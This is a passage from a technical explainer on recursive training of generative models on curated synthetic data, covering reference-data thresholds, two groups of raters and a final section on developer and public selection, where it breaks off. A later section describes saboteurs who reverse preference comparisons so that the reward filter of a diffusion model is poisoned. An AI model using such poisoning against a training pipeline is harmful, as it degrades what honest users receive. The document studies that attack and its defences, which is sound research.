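In 2026, several news items suggested that a loop might need very little human data. According to King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), a single data point from the outside world prevents collapse "in all cases". Caswell (2026), in *The internet is full of AI slop*, wrote that tiny amounts of human data may be enough.

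In *Lost in Retraining*, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) derived the single-point result for exponential families, a class of models that includes the biased coin and the bell curve. In each round, they draw M outputs from the model, add m points from an outside source, and refit by maximum likelihood. "One data point" therefore means one outside point per round (m = 1), not one in total.

A coin example shows why a little fresh data can matter. Suppose each round fits the model to M synthetic tosses and m outside tosses. Let h be the model's probability of heads and q the true one. Each round, sampling moves h at random with a variance of about h(1 − h)/M, and the outside tosses pull it towards q by about m(q − h)/M. Both quantities are inversely proportional to M, so their totals over M rounds do not depend on M. One outside toss per round therefore works as well with a million synthetic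 tosses as with a thousand, but the process takes a thousand times as many rounds.

Jangjoo and colleagues also calculated where the model spends its time in the long run. For large M, the probability density of finding it at parameters θ is proportional to

exp(−2m · KL(q‖p_θ))

as long as this function has a finite total. Where it does not, the model collapses. They confirmed the formula by simulating ten independent two-valued units for ten million rounds, with M = 50 and one outside point per round.

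For a fair coin with m = 1, the formula makes every value of h between 0 and 1 equally likely. The model never gets stuck at all heads or all tails, but its typical error is √(q(1 − q)/(2m + 1)), or 29 percentage points. Reducing this to 5 points takes about 50 outside tosses per round. The problem is worse for rare outputs. With m = 1, if an output truly occurs 1% of the time, the model gives it a probability below 0.1% in almost nine tenths of the rounds.

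In a news article that shares the paper's title, *Lost in Retraining*, Foffano reports that a minimal fraction of outside data ensures enough variability. This is reasonable on average, since the coin's variance h(1 − h) stays at two thirds of its true value over the long run, but we can infer little about accuracy from it.

The phrase "in all cases" goes further than the paper, in which the effect of outside data depends on the model and the source. For example, if the outside toss always comes up heads, the formula has no finite total and the coin collapses to heads. Jangjoo and colleagues add that large neural networks have far more parameters than the theory assumes and work in a different regime. According to King's College London, the published version gives similar evidence for Restricted Boltzmann Machines, a simple type of neural network, and the researchers hope to test larger networks.

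The training method also affects how much synthetic data a model can tolerate. *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) describes an experiment with a training objective that gives less weight to predictions the model is already very confident about. The models tolerated more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they showed signs of collapse.

### Limits on how far a curator can move the model

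All these results concern loops without a curator. With a curator, the reference distribution is no longer a fixed point, because the curator immediately starts to change it. Ferbach and colleagues therefore ask how far a model that starts at p₀ = p_ref moves from the reference data, and how the reward changes along the way.

Their Theorem 2.4 limits the distance. Suppose that in the current model no output is more than R times as common as in the reference data. H(x) is always below K, so in the next model no output can be more than α + (1 − α)KR times as common. For

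R = α / (1 − K(1 − α))

this expression equals R again, and the limit holds in every later round. It follows that KL(pₜ‖p_ref) never exceeds log R. The argument works only if the denominator is positive, which requires

α > (K − 1)/K

Choosing between two outputs therefore requires more than 50% reference data, choosing among four requires more than 75%, and choosing among twenty requires more than 95%. With K = 2 and α = 2/3, R is 2, so no output can become more than twice as common as in the reference data. The limit is very loose close to the threshold. For example, α = 0.51 allows an output to become 25 times as common.

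Theorem 2.3 concerns the reward and holds for any pool size and any positive α. In terms of the reference share, it states that in every round from the first onwards

Eₜ[w] ≥ E_ref[w] + α²(1 − α) · ((K − 1)/K) · Var_ref[w] / w\*

where w\* is again the highest choice weight. The curator thus keeps a lasting gain over the reference data, although the theorem does not show that the reward rises in every round. The proof uses the fact that each model contains the reference distribution with weight α. Every output therefore keeps at least α times its reference share, and the curator always has some reward variance to work with.

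In the three-output example, with choice weights of 1, 2 and 4, the initial mean is 1.6. With K = 2 and α = 2/3, the theorem guarantees a mean of at least 1.616, and the loop settles at about 1.71. The guarantee is least informative when α is small, because the guaranteed gain approaches zero while the real gain is at its largest.

Ferbach and colleagues compare the two theorems to RLHF and its penalty. But the theorems do not show that the loop converges, because a model could stay within the bound and keep changing.

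### When the loop settles

Zhao and colleagues prove that it does settle when α exceeds (K − 1)/K, the same threshold as in Theorem 2.4. Their argument compares two versions of the loop whose models differ by a total variation distance d. One can draw a pool from each so that any given place holds the same output in both with probability 1 − d. The pools then differ somewhere with probability at most K · d. When they are identical, the curator faces the same choice in both, so the distributions of curated outputs also differ by at most K · d. The reference data are the same in both versions and make up a fraction α of the next training set. The distance between the next models is therefore at most

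K(1 − α) · d

If α is above the threshold, K(1 − α) is less than 1 and every round brings the two versions closer together. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, the loop then has exactly one fixed point and approaches it from any starting model. Without reference data, the starting model determines which outputs can survive. With K = 2 and α = 2/3, the distance to the fixed point falls by at least a third per round and is below 2% of its original value after ten rounds.

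The proof does not require a highest reward, so it also covers the earlier example of a curator who always prefers larger numbers. That curator's choices would otherwise shift a bell curve to the right without end, but with finite pools and enough reference data, the loop has a fixed point.

Reference data also make the outcome less sensitive to small changes in taste. Let η be the largest change in any output's reward, and let ρ = K(1 − α). Zhao and colleagues prove that the change moves the model by at most ηρ/(4(1 − ρ)) in total variation, however many rounds follow. With K = 2 and α = 2/3, changing the choice weights by up to 1% shifts at most half a percentage point of the model's output. Without reference data, a change of this size can eventually replace the entire output.

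### Below the threshold

For a service that shows its users four images, the threshold is more than 75% reference data, which would be demanding. Meeting it is sufficient for stability, but nobody has shown that it is necessary. The threshold comes from a worst case in which H(x) is close to K, which happens only when an output is rare and the curator likes it far more than the alternatives. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether loops with finite pools always converge below the threshold.

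Their results for very large pools suggest that the threshold is too strict. As K grows, (K − 1)/K approaches 1, which would leave almost no room for synthetic data. But when they analyse infinitely large pools directly, they find that any positive α is enough, as long as the first model gives positive probability to the highest-reward outputs and the choice weights do not come arbitrarily close to zero. Their proof measures distance by the largest and smallest ratios between two distributions, because total variation does not necessarily shrink in every round.

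With only two kinds of output, the loop converges for any positive α and any pool size. In the earlier example of cats and dogs, if we plot the share of cats in the next model against their share in the current one, the curve always rises, but it flattens as cats become more common because extra cats increasingly compete with each other. Because of the reference data, the curve starts above 0% and ends below 100%. It therefore crosses the diagonal, where the two shares are equal, exactly once, and the share of cats moves steadily towards that crossing from either side. The open cases involve at least three levels of reward.

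If the best outputs have zero probability in the first model, a threshold can appear even for very large pools. Zhao and colleagues require α to exceed 1/I, where I is the average of w\*/(w\* − w(x)) over the reference data and w\* is the highest weight. For example, if outputs become steadily rarer as their weight rises, with density 2(1 − v) at a fraction v of the highest weight, then I = 2 and α must exceed one half. With less reference data, no ordinary distribution satisfies the fixed-point equation.

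### Where the loop settles

For very large pools, the fixed point has an explicit formula. It must satisfy the following equation, where c is the model's mean choice weight:

p(x) = α · p_ref(x) + (1 − α) · p(x) · w(x)/c

Solving for p(x) gives

p(x) = α · p_ref(x) / (1 − (1 − α) · w(x)/c)

and c takes the value that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Zhao and colleagues prove that only one such value exists and that it lies above (1 − α) · w\*. With 10% reference data, the mean choice weight therefore ends up above 90% of its maximum.

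For α = 0.5 in the three-output example, c is 2.33, and C's share is 0.5 · 0.1 / (1 − 0.5 · 4/2.33), or about 35%. The table gives the shares at which the loop settles for several values of α. The figures for K = 2 come from repeating the pairwise update until the shares stop changing.

| Reference share α | A / B / C, K = 2 | A / B / C, very large K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% / 30% / 10% | 60% / 30% / 10% |
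| 2/3 | 54.9% / 32.3% / 12.8% | 48.3% / 30.5% / 21.3% |
| 1/2 | 49.4% / 33.6% / 16.9% | 38.2% / 26.3% / 35.5% |
| 1/10 | 10.7% / 9.8% / 79.5% | 8.0% / 5.9% / 86.1% |
| 1/100 | 1.0% / 0.9% / 98.1% | 0.8% / 0.6% / 98.6% |
| 0 | 0% / 0% / 100% | 0% / 0% / 100% |

Among the mixed loops in the table, only the one in the two-thirds row is above the threshold proved for pairwise choice, but the pairwise loop converges in the other rows too. Pool size affects where the loop ends up when reference data are included, whereas without them it affected only the speed. A larger pool lets the curator shift the model further in each round, while the reference data pull it back by the same amount whatever the pool size.

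Stability and diversity need different amounts of reference data. In this example, 1% is enough to stabilize the loop, but the resulting model produces C more than 98% of the time. With very large pools, α must be about 69% to keep C at or below 20%, which is twice its share in the reference data.

When α is small, an output with choice weight w keeps a share of roughly α · p_ref(x)/(1 − w/w\*). For A and B together this comes to about 1.4α, so doubling the reference data doubles their combined share. The single outside data point that protects the coin from random drift would do little here, because one reference item among a thousand curated outputs would leave A and B with a combined share of about 0.14%.

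Even a stable loop can be very sensitive to small changes in the curator's preferences. Suppose again that C comes in a black and a white version, with 7% and 3% of the reference data. If the curator likes them equally, the pool is very large and α = 0.1, the loop settles at 60% black and 26% white. Raising white's choice weight by 1% moves the fixed point to 42% black and 44% white. With α = 0.5, the same change raises white only from 10.6% to 11.1%. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for very large pools, the shift in the model approaches zero as the change in reward does, but they give no bound on the ratio between the two.

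### Experiments with mixed data

Ferbach and colleagues repeated their eight-cluster test with equal parts real and curated data. The model remained spread over the clusters but produced more points in the favoured one, which had taken over completely without real data. If points in the favoured cluster win nearly every comparison with points elsewhere, the theory predicts that its share s satisfies s = 0.5/8 + 0.5 · (1 − (1 − s)²), which gives 35%, up from 12.5% in the real data. The test used pairwise choice with α = 1/2, exactly at the threshold, where the proofs no longer apply.

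When the CIFAR-10 run that rewarded a classifier's confidence was repeated with two thirds real images, the average reward rose and then levelled off, and the ten classes kept nearly equal shares. Precision increased, as it had without real images, but the Fréchet inception distance changed much less than before.

Some of this stability follows from the mixture. Each class makes up a tenth of the real images, so if the model fits the mixture perfectly, no class can fall below two thirds of that, or 6.7%. The fact that the reward levelled off is more informative, because it suggests that the loop was at or near a fixed point.

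The loop may also have stayed stable with much less real data than the theorems require. Ferbach and colleagues kept one generated image in 20, so if every image appeared in only one pool, K was 20 and the proved threshold was 95%. They tested only one mixture on CIFAR-10, so the experiment does not show how little real data would have been enough.

### New data or the same data again

The fixed-point formulas depend on the reference data only through their distribution, p_ref. If the supply is unlimited, the formulas give the same result whether a developer collects new human data every round or reuses the same files, because both have the same distribution. Zhao and colleagues also allow the reference data to come from the first model instead of humans, which anchors the loop to that model and any errors it has.

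With finite datasets, it matters whether the human data are new each round or reused. Suppose that a model without a curator estimates an average from 1,000 items per round, of which 100 are human and 900 come from the previous model. If the 100 human items are new each time, their errors partly cancel over the rounds, and the estimate becomes as accurate as a direct average of 190 human items. If the same 100 are reused, their error never goes away and the synthetic data add more noise, so the estimate becomes only as accurate as an average of 68 human items.

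Reused reference data also cannot supply a kind of image that the original files lack, whereas newly collected data might. In the extreme case of the coin, a new toss in every round prevents collapse, but repeating one recorded toss makes the model collapse to that result.

Alemohammad and colleagues ran both kinds of loop with image generators. Reusing the same real data in every round only delayed the loss of quality or variety, but enough new real data prevented it. Xie and Hu likewise report in their survey that collapse typically appears within a few generations if a loop receives too little fresh real data. These results are worse than predicted by the theorems above, under which reused data can keep the loop near a fixed, if imperfect, reference. Neural networks also make systematic fitting errors, which are missing from the formulas that assume unlimited data and perfect fits.

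Dey and Donoho stress, however, that real data are hard to tell from synthetic data, and they regard accumulation as realistic partly because it does not require developers to separate the two. Maintaining a fixed reference share does require this. If a developer aims for α = 2/3 by collecting new material from the web, but a third of that material is curated output from the current model, the true share is only 44%. For pairwise choice, that drop takes the loop from above the proved threshold to below it.

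## Two groups of raters with opposed tastes

When every curator shares one taste, a loop without reference data ends with only the outputs that suit that taste best. Two papers divide the curators into two groups with different tastes, and both arrive at the same equation. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati and colleagues (2026) let the first group make each choice with probability q and the second group make it otherwise, and ask whether the loop keeps outputs that suit both tastes. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) treat the second group as saboteurs and ask whether the loop still produces what the first group likes.

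### One update for both papers

Curators still choose from pools of K outputs by the Bradley–Terry rule, and for now the developer trains only on their choices. Each group has its own choice weights, w₁(x) and w₂(x), and one member of one group judges each pool. A fraction q of the training set therefore follows the first group's taste, and the rest follows the second group's. With very large pools, the next model is

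pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · ( q · w₁(x)/Eₜ[w₁] + (1 − q) · w₂(x)/Eₜ[w₂] )

Wei and Zhang write φ = 1 − q for the hostile share of users and let the hostile reward change from round to round.

The denominators can keep either group's favourites from disappearing. Eₜ[w₂] measures how well the current model's outputs suit the second group. If that group's favourites become rarer, Eₜ[w₂] falls, and each of the group's choices raises the probability of those favourites by a larger factor. This happens because the group makes the same number of choices however poorly the outputs suit it, so those choices are spread over fewer favourites. Population geneticists use a similar equation for organisms that live in several habitats, each of which supplies a fixed share of the next generation.

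### Two outputs and two groups

Suppose a model produces only two outputs, A and B. The majority group gives A a choice weight of 4 and B a weight of 1, while the minority group gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 4. If A's share is a, the mean choice weight is 1 + 3a for the majority and 4 − 3a for the minority, and A's share in the next round is

a · ( 4q/(1 + 3a) + (1 − q)/(4 − 3a) )

With q = 0.7 and an even start, A rises to 62%, 69%, 74%, 77% and 79% over five rounds and settles at 83%. In general it settles where the bracket equals 1, at a = (5q − 1)/3.

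When A's share reaches 83%, the mean weight is 3.5 for the majority and 1.5 for the minority. The majority's choices multiply B's share by 1/3.5, or 0.29, and the minority's multiply it by 4/1.5, or 2.67. The average of these factors, weighted 70 to 30, is exactly 1, so B stops declining. At the start, when the mixture was even, the minority's factor for B was only 1.6.

That factor rises towards a limit of 4 as B vanishes. When B is very rare, its combined factor is q/4 + 4(1 − q). At q = 0.7 this is 1.375, so B recovers. The combined factor falls to 1 at q = 0.8 and 0.625 at q = 0.9, and the minority's output disappears whenever q is 0.8 or above. Smaller minorities can keep their output if preferences are stronger. If each group gives its favourite a weight of w instead of 4, both outputs survive as long as q is below w/(w + 1), so a minority that makes 10% of the choices needs a weight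 above 9.

The variable q counts choices rather than people, so a small group can act as the majority if it makes most of the choices. For example, a few very active people gave most of the ratings that trained LAION's aesthetic predictor. Falahati and colleagues note that a developer can also set q as a matter of policy by deciding how often each preference governs selection.

### Outputs that neither group likes

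Falahati and colleagues prove results for models with any number of outputs. For each group, they define a favoured region, which contains the outputs whose reward is within a small margin ε of the highest reward for that group. They assume that the two regions do not overlap and that the first model gives some probability to both.

They first consider the outputs outside the two regions, and assume that every round's update multiplies the probability of each one by at most a constant ρ below 1. The total probability of these outputs then shrinks by at least that factor per round. With ρ = 0.8, at most 11% of it remains after ten rounds.

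The argument depends heavily on this assumption, which excludes popular compromises. Suppose the example also has an output C, to which both groups give a weight of v. Once A and B have settled, C's factor is 2v/5, whatever the value of q, as long as both A and B survive. C therefore dies out if v is below 2.5 and spreads if v is above it. At v = 3, C takes over completely if the groups are equal, but if q = 0.7, the loop settles at 85% C and 15% A, and B disappears.

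Falahati and colleagues acknowledge this case and say that such an output belongs in the analysis as an additional favoured region. But that changes the conclusion, because opposed groups then no longer guarantee variety. In this example, a model that produces only the compromise C has lost variety, but both groups like its outputs more on average. Each group's mean choice weight is 3, compared with 2.5 for the even mixture of A and B.

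### How the two regions divide the rest

Once the probability outside the two favoured regions has gone, how those regions share the model's output depends on leakage, when a group sometimes picks from the other group's region. Let κ₁ be an upper limit on the weight the first group gives to outputs in the second region, as a fraction of the weight it gives to outputs in its own. Let κ₂ be the corresponding limit for the second group. In the example with A and B, both are 1/4.

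Let a be the first region's share. The first group picks from its own region with probability at least a/(a + κ₁(1 − a)). It makes a fraction q of all choices, so if the share has settled, then

a ≥ q · a/(a + κ₁(1 − a))

Cancelling a and rearranging gives a lower bound, and the same argument for the second group gives an upper bound:

(q − κ₁)/(1 − κ₁) ≤ a ≤ q/(1 − κ₂)

Falahati and colleagues prove that if q lies between κ₁ and 1 − κ₂, the first region's share eventually stays within these bounds, up to an arbitrarily small margin. Neither region can then disappear. The table compares the bounds with the exact results for A and B in very large pools.

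| Majority's share of choices, q | Share at which A settles | Range the bounds allow |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 33–67% |
| 60% | 67% | 47–80% |
| 70% | 83% | 60–93% |
| 75% | 92% | 67–100% |
| 80% | 100% | 73–100% |

The theorem guarantees that both outputs survive when q is between 0.25 and 0.75, but they actually survive when q is between 0.2 and 0.8. The guaranteed range is narrower because each bound ignores what a region gains through leakage. For example, the lower bound leaves out every time the minority picks A.

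As leakage vanishes, both bounds approach q. If the groups never pick from each other's regions, a group that makes 70% of the choices gets 70% of the output. In the example, leakage raises the majority's share from 70% to 83%, because the minority's occasional choices of A help A more than the majority's occasional choices of B help B.

The reward variance also stays above zero. At the 83% split, the variance of the choice weight is 1.25 for each group, whereas under a single taste it would fall to zero. This guarantees variety between the regions but not within them, because the groups can still narrow the model to the outputs in each region that score slightly better. Falahati and colleagues prove that if each group likes all the outputs in a region equally, those outputs keep the proportions relative to one another that they had in the first model.

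The results extend to more than two groups. If each of M groups gives its own favourite a weight of 4 and every other output a weight of 1, all M favourites survive exactly when every group makes more than 1/(M + 3) of the choices. With ten groups, this threshold is 7.7%, close to the 10% that each group would make if all were equal. Many small groups can therefore preserve many outputs, but a group only somewhat smaller than the others may still lose its favourite.

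### The split as a bargain

Falahati and colleagues interpret the fully separated case as a weighted Nash bargaining solution. In Nash's theory of bargaining, two parties who can reach several agreements each have a disagreement point, the utility they get if talks fail. The weighted solution is the agreement that maximises

(first party's gain)^q · (second party's gain)^(1 − q)

where each gain is the party's utility minus its disagreement point, and q is the first party's bargaining power.

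The possible agreements are mixtures of two fixed distributions, one in each favoured region. A group's utility is its average reward, and its disagreement point is the reward it gets when the other region's share is 1. If the first region's share is a, the first group's gain is proportional to a and the second's to 1 − a. The weighted product of the gains is proportional to a^q · (1 − a)^(1 − q), which is highest at a = q. The loop reaches the same split when there is no leakage.

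The theorem ranks only mixtures of these two distributions, so it does not cover a compromise output outside both regions, which might be better for both groups. The best split, q, also does not depend on how much either group cares, because multiplying one group's rewards by ten leaves it unchanged.

A related result holds with leakage too. Under the large-pool update, the product

Eₜ[w₁]^q · Eₜ[w₂]^(1 − q)

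never falls. To see why, write M(x) for the factor by which the update multiplies the probability of x. The factor by which a group's mean choice weight grows in a round equals the average of M over that group's choices. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Averaging over the two groups, the logarithm of the product therefore rises by at least the average of log M(x) over the next model's outputs. That average is KL(pₜ₊₁‖pₜ), which is never negative.

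The loop therefore moves towards the distribution with the highest product, provided the first model gives every output some probability. For A and B, the product is (1 + 3a)^q · (4 − 3a)^(1 − q), and with q = 0.7 it peaks at a = 83%. This is again a weighted Nash product, but with each group's utility measured by its mean choice weight and the disagreement points set at zero. Setting them at 1, the weight each group gives to its less preferred output, would move the peak to 70%. The difference between 0 and 1 matters less as the weight each group gives to its favourite grows, which is why the two solutions agree under full separation.

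### Small pools favour the majority

All these results assume very large pools. When the two groups have opposed tastes, pool size affects which outputs survive as well as the speed of the loop, whereas it affected only the speed with one shared taste and no reference data.

When curators choose between two outputs, their tastes matter only if one output is A and the other is B. The majority then picks A 80% of the time, and the minority picks it 20% of the time. With q = 0.7, curators pick A in 62% of these mixed pairs, whatever its current share. A single rater who gave A a weight of 3.1 and B a weight of 1.9 would pick A equally often, so the loop behaves as it would with that rater alone, and A displaces B. With pairwise choice, any majority, however small, eliminates the output the minority prefers.

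Larger pools help the minority because its raters can pick a single B over many As. The table shows the largest majority at which a rare B still becomes more common.

| Pool size K | B recovers if the majority's share is below |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 65% |
| 16 | 76% |
| Very large | 80% |

A minority that makes 30% of the choices can thus keep its output when pools are very large, but not when users choose among four images, as on Midjourney. Complete separation only partly solves this. Choosing from a pool of K can multiply an output's share by at most K, so a minority that makes a fraction 1 − q of the choices can save its favourite only if (1 − q) · K is above 1. This condition holds with K = 4 and q = 0.7, but the majority's region still settles at about 88%, above the 70% of choices the majority makes.

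Falahati and colleagues prove that for bounded rewards, the gap between a finite pool of size K and an infinite one shrinks roughly as √(log K / K). They simulated pools of 16 to 1,024 outputs. The loop moved more slowly with pools of 16 and 32, and from 256 upwards it was nearly indistinguishable from the infinite case. These simulations support the formula for large automated pools, but they did not include the smaller pools that people usually see.

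### Experiments with competing rewards

In the simplest experiment, Falahati and colleagues placed two reward centres in a plane, at (2, 2) and (8, 8). Each reward was the negative squared distance to its centre. The first model was a single Gaussian halfway between them. In each of 50 rounds, the researchers drew 100 candidates, made 500 selections, each using one of the two rewards at random, and refitted the model. The model was limited to one cluster for the first ten rounds and to two after that.

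With q = 0.5, the model ended with one cluster near each centre, whereas a comparison run with a single reward narrowed to one small area. Giving the model two clusters to match the two tastes made the first result easier to reach, but the comparison run also had two clusters and still collapsed. When the researchers varied q from 0.1 to 0.9, the weights of the two clusters closely followed q.

Both clusters survived when the centres were 4 or 6 apart, but they merged into a compromise between the centres when the distance was below about 2. The large-pool update predicts something similar. Suppose the choice weight is e^r, the groups are equal, and the centres are a distance D apart. If the model is concentrated at the midpoint, the update multiplies the probability of an output a distance s from the midpoint towards one centre by e^(−s²) · cosh(Ds). This factor never exceeds 1 when D is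 at most √2, so the model stays at the midpoint for distances up to about 1.4. Just beyond that, it splits into two compromises that are still close together.

A separate simulation of the infinite-pool update measured how far the split was from q. The typical error was 13 percentage points at a distance of 1 and less than one point at a distance of 2. Falahati and colleagues also report that probability outside the favoured regions decays exponentially, but they give conflicting figures for the rate. Their discussion says the decay is about ten times as fast at a distance of 8 as at 2, while their table gives almost the same rate for both.

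For photographs, they used the CIFAR-10 setup of Ferbach and colleagues. Each reward was proportional to a classifier's probability for one target class. After 25 rounds, they measured the entropy of the classes, which is 0 if every image shows the same class and 2.30 if all ten are equally common. They also measured the Fréchet inception distance, for which lower values are better.

| Rewards, used equally often | Class entropy | Fréchet inception distance |
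|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 77.6 |
| 3 | 1.36 | 64.2 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 44.5 |
| 5 | 1.69 | 35.9 |

Using more rewards preserved more variety and kept the images closer to the real ones. This is partly a result of how variety and closeness were measured, because a model rewarded for five of the ten classes is bound to resemble the real collection more than one rewarded for a single class. With two rewards, the entropy was 1.10. Two equally common classes alone would give 0.69, so other classes must still have been present.

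When the groups were unequal, the results were far from the simple rule that the split equals q. When one of two rewards governed 40% of the choices, the entropy was 0.79. At 30% it was only 0.036. If only the two target classes remained, the split was about 99.4 to 0.6, whereas a 70–30 split would have an entropy of 0.61. At 20% the entropy was 0.113, higher than at 30%, so chance probably affected the individual runs. Falahati and colleagues describe the unequal runs as partial collapse towards the dominant preference. Small pools, leakage between classes or imperfect training could cause this. The experiment supports the benefit of several rewards better than it supports the predicted split.

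Another set of runs replaced the classifier with three learned reward models. Two of them, PickScore and ImageReward, were trained on people's preferences among generated images, and the third was LAION's aesthetic predictor. With a single reward, the Fréchet inception distance worsened to between 60 and 72. It stabilised at 52 to 58 with pairs of rewards and stayed near 44 with all three. The variance of a reward survived mainly when that reward was used in the selection. When only PickScore and ImageReward were used, the variance of the aesthetic score fell to about the level it reached under a single reward. Curation by several groups therefore protects the tastes of the groups that take part, but a group left out gains little.

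Two experiments used text. In the first, a small GPT-2 model wrote passages for 20 rounds while two rewards favoured different lengths. Passage lengths stayed more varied the further apart the two target lengths were. This loop also kept selected passages from earlier rounds, which by itself slows the loss of variety.

The second experiment used Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters. In each of 30 rounds, the model wrote 500 texts, which one reward model scored for helpfulness and another for safety. Selecting for only one quality reduced the other, while selecting for each half the time kept both at competitive levels. The share of distinct word pairs in the model's texts was about 0.60 with both rewards, compared with 0.47 to 0.49 with only one. The growth in perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts held-out text, was roughly 6 with both rewards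 and 8 to 9 with only one. A text can be both helpful and safe, so these qualities are less opposed than A and B, and the result may come as much from compromise as from separate favourites.

### When the second group is hostile

The update is the same whether group 2 is a minority or a group of saboteurs. A plain-language summary of Wei and Zhang's paper gives the example of a company that hires people to repeatedly "like" a rival's low-quality outputs. If group 2 is made up of such people, the survival of its favourites is no longer a good result.

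Wei and Zhang track the mean choice weight of the genuine users, Eₜ[w₁]. For very large pools, multiplying the update by w₁(x) and summing over all outputs gives the exact change:

Eₜ₊₁[w₁] = Eₜ[w₁] + q · Varₜ[w₁]/Eₜ[w₁] + (1 − q) · Covₜ[w₁, w₂]/Eₜ[w₂]

The first added term is the genuine users' contribution, and it is never negative. The second depends on the covariance between the two groups' choice weights, which is positive when the two groups tend to like the same outputs more than average. If the covariance is positive, the genuine users' mean choice weight rises. If it is negative, the outcome depends on which term is larger. Wei and Zhang derive upper and lower bounds for finite pools using the same two terms.

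Genuine users can still benefit when the covariance is negative. The covariance is always negative for A and B, but with q = 0.7 and an even start, the majority's mean weight rises from 2.5 to 3.5, compared with 4 without the second group. Saboteurs who make 20% of the choices or less would have no lasting effect, because B would disappear, as it does for any minority of that size.

Saboteurs can have a disproportionate influence if they are more determined than ordinary users. Suppose they pick B whenever a pool contains it, while genuine users keep their weights of 4 for A and 1 for B. When pools are very large, A's share of the output then settles at q − φ/3, so saboteurs who make only 10% of the choices keep B at 13% indefinitely. With pairwise choice they could not keep B in the output, since it would win only 28% of its contests with A.

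The covariance is taken over the outputs of the current model, so its sign can change during the loop. Two groups might agree that blurred pictures are bad but disagree about which sharp ones are best. While blurred pictures are common, the covariance is positive and both groups benefit. Once the blurred pictures are gone, only the disagreement remains and the covariance turns negative. Wei and Zhang conclude that the loop reaches the genuine users' maximum when the covariance is positive, but this follows only if the covariance stays positive throughout the loop.

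### Why real data do not undo the damage

Reference data pull the model towards their own distribution, whoever the curators are. This limits how far saboteurs can move the model, but also how far genuine users can improve it.

Wei and Zhang prove a lower bound on the genuine users' mean choice weight when the developer mixes in real data. If the covariance is never negative, the mean stays at least as high as in the real data. If the covariance becomes negative, the bound falls below that level and no longer guarantees this. That doesn't prove the mean must fall, since it may be well above the bound.

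In the example, if determined saboteurs make 40% of the choices and pools are very large, A settles at 47% without reference data. If half of every training set is reference data, drawn from an even mixture of A and B, A settles at 49%. With the same amount of reference data and no saboteurs, it would have settled at 70%. The reference data bring A almost back to its original 50%, but they cannot recover the improvement that honest curation would have produced.

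### Hostile curation on CIFAR-10

Wei and Zhang tested the idea with a simulated population that ranked the ten CIFAR-10 classes, with rewards running from 10 for airplanes and 9 for automobiles down to 1 for trucks. In each round, a diffusion model produced 50,000 images and a reward model selected 25,000 of them for retraining. The reward model was trained on comparisons between pairs of images, and the attacker could reverse 20% of those comparisons.

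With honest comparisons, the average reward rose steadily and airplanes became more common. The researchers tried several automated ways of choosing which comparisons to reverse. Under the one they studied over many rounds, the average reward fell continuously, and the model came to produce mostly images from classes near the bottom of the ranking, such as horses and ships. A similar experiment with the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 had the same outcome. Image quality did not noticeably decline, so checking it alone might not have revealed the attack.

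A single round of attack had a modest effect, and the harm came from repeated rounds. In one round, honest selection raised the average reward to 6.36, while the attacks left it between 5.47 and 5.65. The average would be 5.5 if all ten classes were equally common, so one attacked round roughly cancelled the usual gain.

Reversing random comparisons was less effective. In theory, random reversals weaken a preference without changing which image is preferred. If users prefer one image to another 90% of the time, reversing a random fifth of the comparisons reduces this to 74%. In the main run, the model still produced a reasonable share of airplanes and automobiles. But results varied widely between runs, with the average reward rising in the later rounds of one further run and gradually falling in another.

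In the theory's equation, hostile and genuine users choose separately and the training set contains both groups' choices, but in the experiment a single reward model trained on the altered comparisons selected every image. Its errors could therefore affect all the selected images, not just a fifth of them. This makes the results better evidence about attacks on a learned filter, such as LAION's, than about hostile users who vote for bad pictures among many honest users.

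When Wei and Zhang added real images in various proportions, the classes moved back towards their real frequencies but not towards the users' favourites, as the theory suggests. They also doubt that filtering out unusual choices is a safe defence, because it could remove the genuine preferences of minority groups. A small group with unusual taste can make the same choices as a small group of saboteurs, so a developer needs information about who the curators are or why they chose as they did to tell the groups apart.

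### Raters who average into one taste

Disagreement among raters does not always preserve variety. Zhao and colleagues also allow for differences between raters, but they represent them as random noise on each candidate's reward. The noise on one candidate is independent of the noise on the others in the same pool. They prove that with very large pools only the average matters. Each output x behaves as if it had a single choice weight

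Q(x) = E[e^(r(x) + ε(x))]

where ε(x) is the noise and E averages over it. Without reference data, the loop then narrows to the outputs with the highest Q among those that the first model can produce.

In the example, this means that a different person, drawn at random from the two groups, judges each candidate in a pool. A then has a weight of 4 with probability 0.7 and 1 with probability 0.3, for an average of 3.1, while B's average is 1.9. Each large-pool round multiplies the ratio of A to B by 3.1/1.9, or 1.63. From an even start, A reaches 92% after five rounds and over 99% after ten, and B eventually disappears. If the same people had each judged whole pools, B would have settled at 17%.

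The two models differ in when they average. If one person judges the whole pool, their weight for B is divided by their average weight for everything in the pool, so a member of the minority who sees a pool full of As gives the few Bs a large advantage. If a different person judges each candidate, a high score for B may come from someone who would have scored A low, but it competes with scores for A from people who like A. The minority's dislike of the rest of the pool then has no effect on the choice.

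Falahati and colleagues argue that the noise model describes people who share one preference and deviate from it at random, not people with competing preferences. Zhao and colleagues intend it to cover both. Which model fits depends partly on how the developer collects judgements. When a user picks one of four images, a single person compares them all, as in the two-group model, although a pool of four gives the minority limited protection. When annotators score separate images and a developer trains one predictor on their scores, as LAION did, the system is closer to the averaged model. A developer who wants to keep both tastes could train a separate predictor for each group and alternate between the two when selecting from large pools.

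## The developer selects first and the public second

On many services, two parties select outputs in succession. The developer filters the data before training, and users then share some of the released model's outputs and ignore the rest. In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) ask which outputs survive if this continues indefinitely. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn’t Have to Collapse*, the same four researchers study two sets of preferences that take turns, so only one set governs each choice.

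In each round, the developer draws pools of outputs from the dataset, picks from them by the Bradley–Terry rule according to its own reward, r_D, and trains the next model on its picks. The public then chooses among the released model's outputs according to a different reward, r_P, and its picks join the dataset for the next round. Nothing leaves the dataset, but the original data eventually make up a negligible share of it. Both rewards stay fixed, and each side's favourites are the outputs it rewards most.

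### Agreement, overlap and conflict

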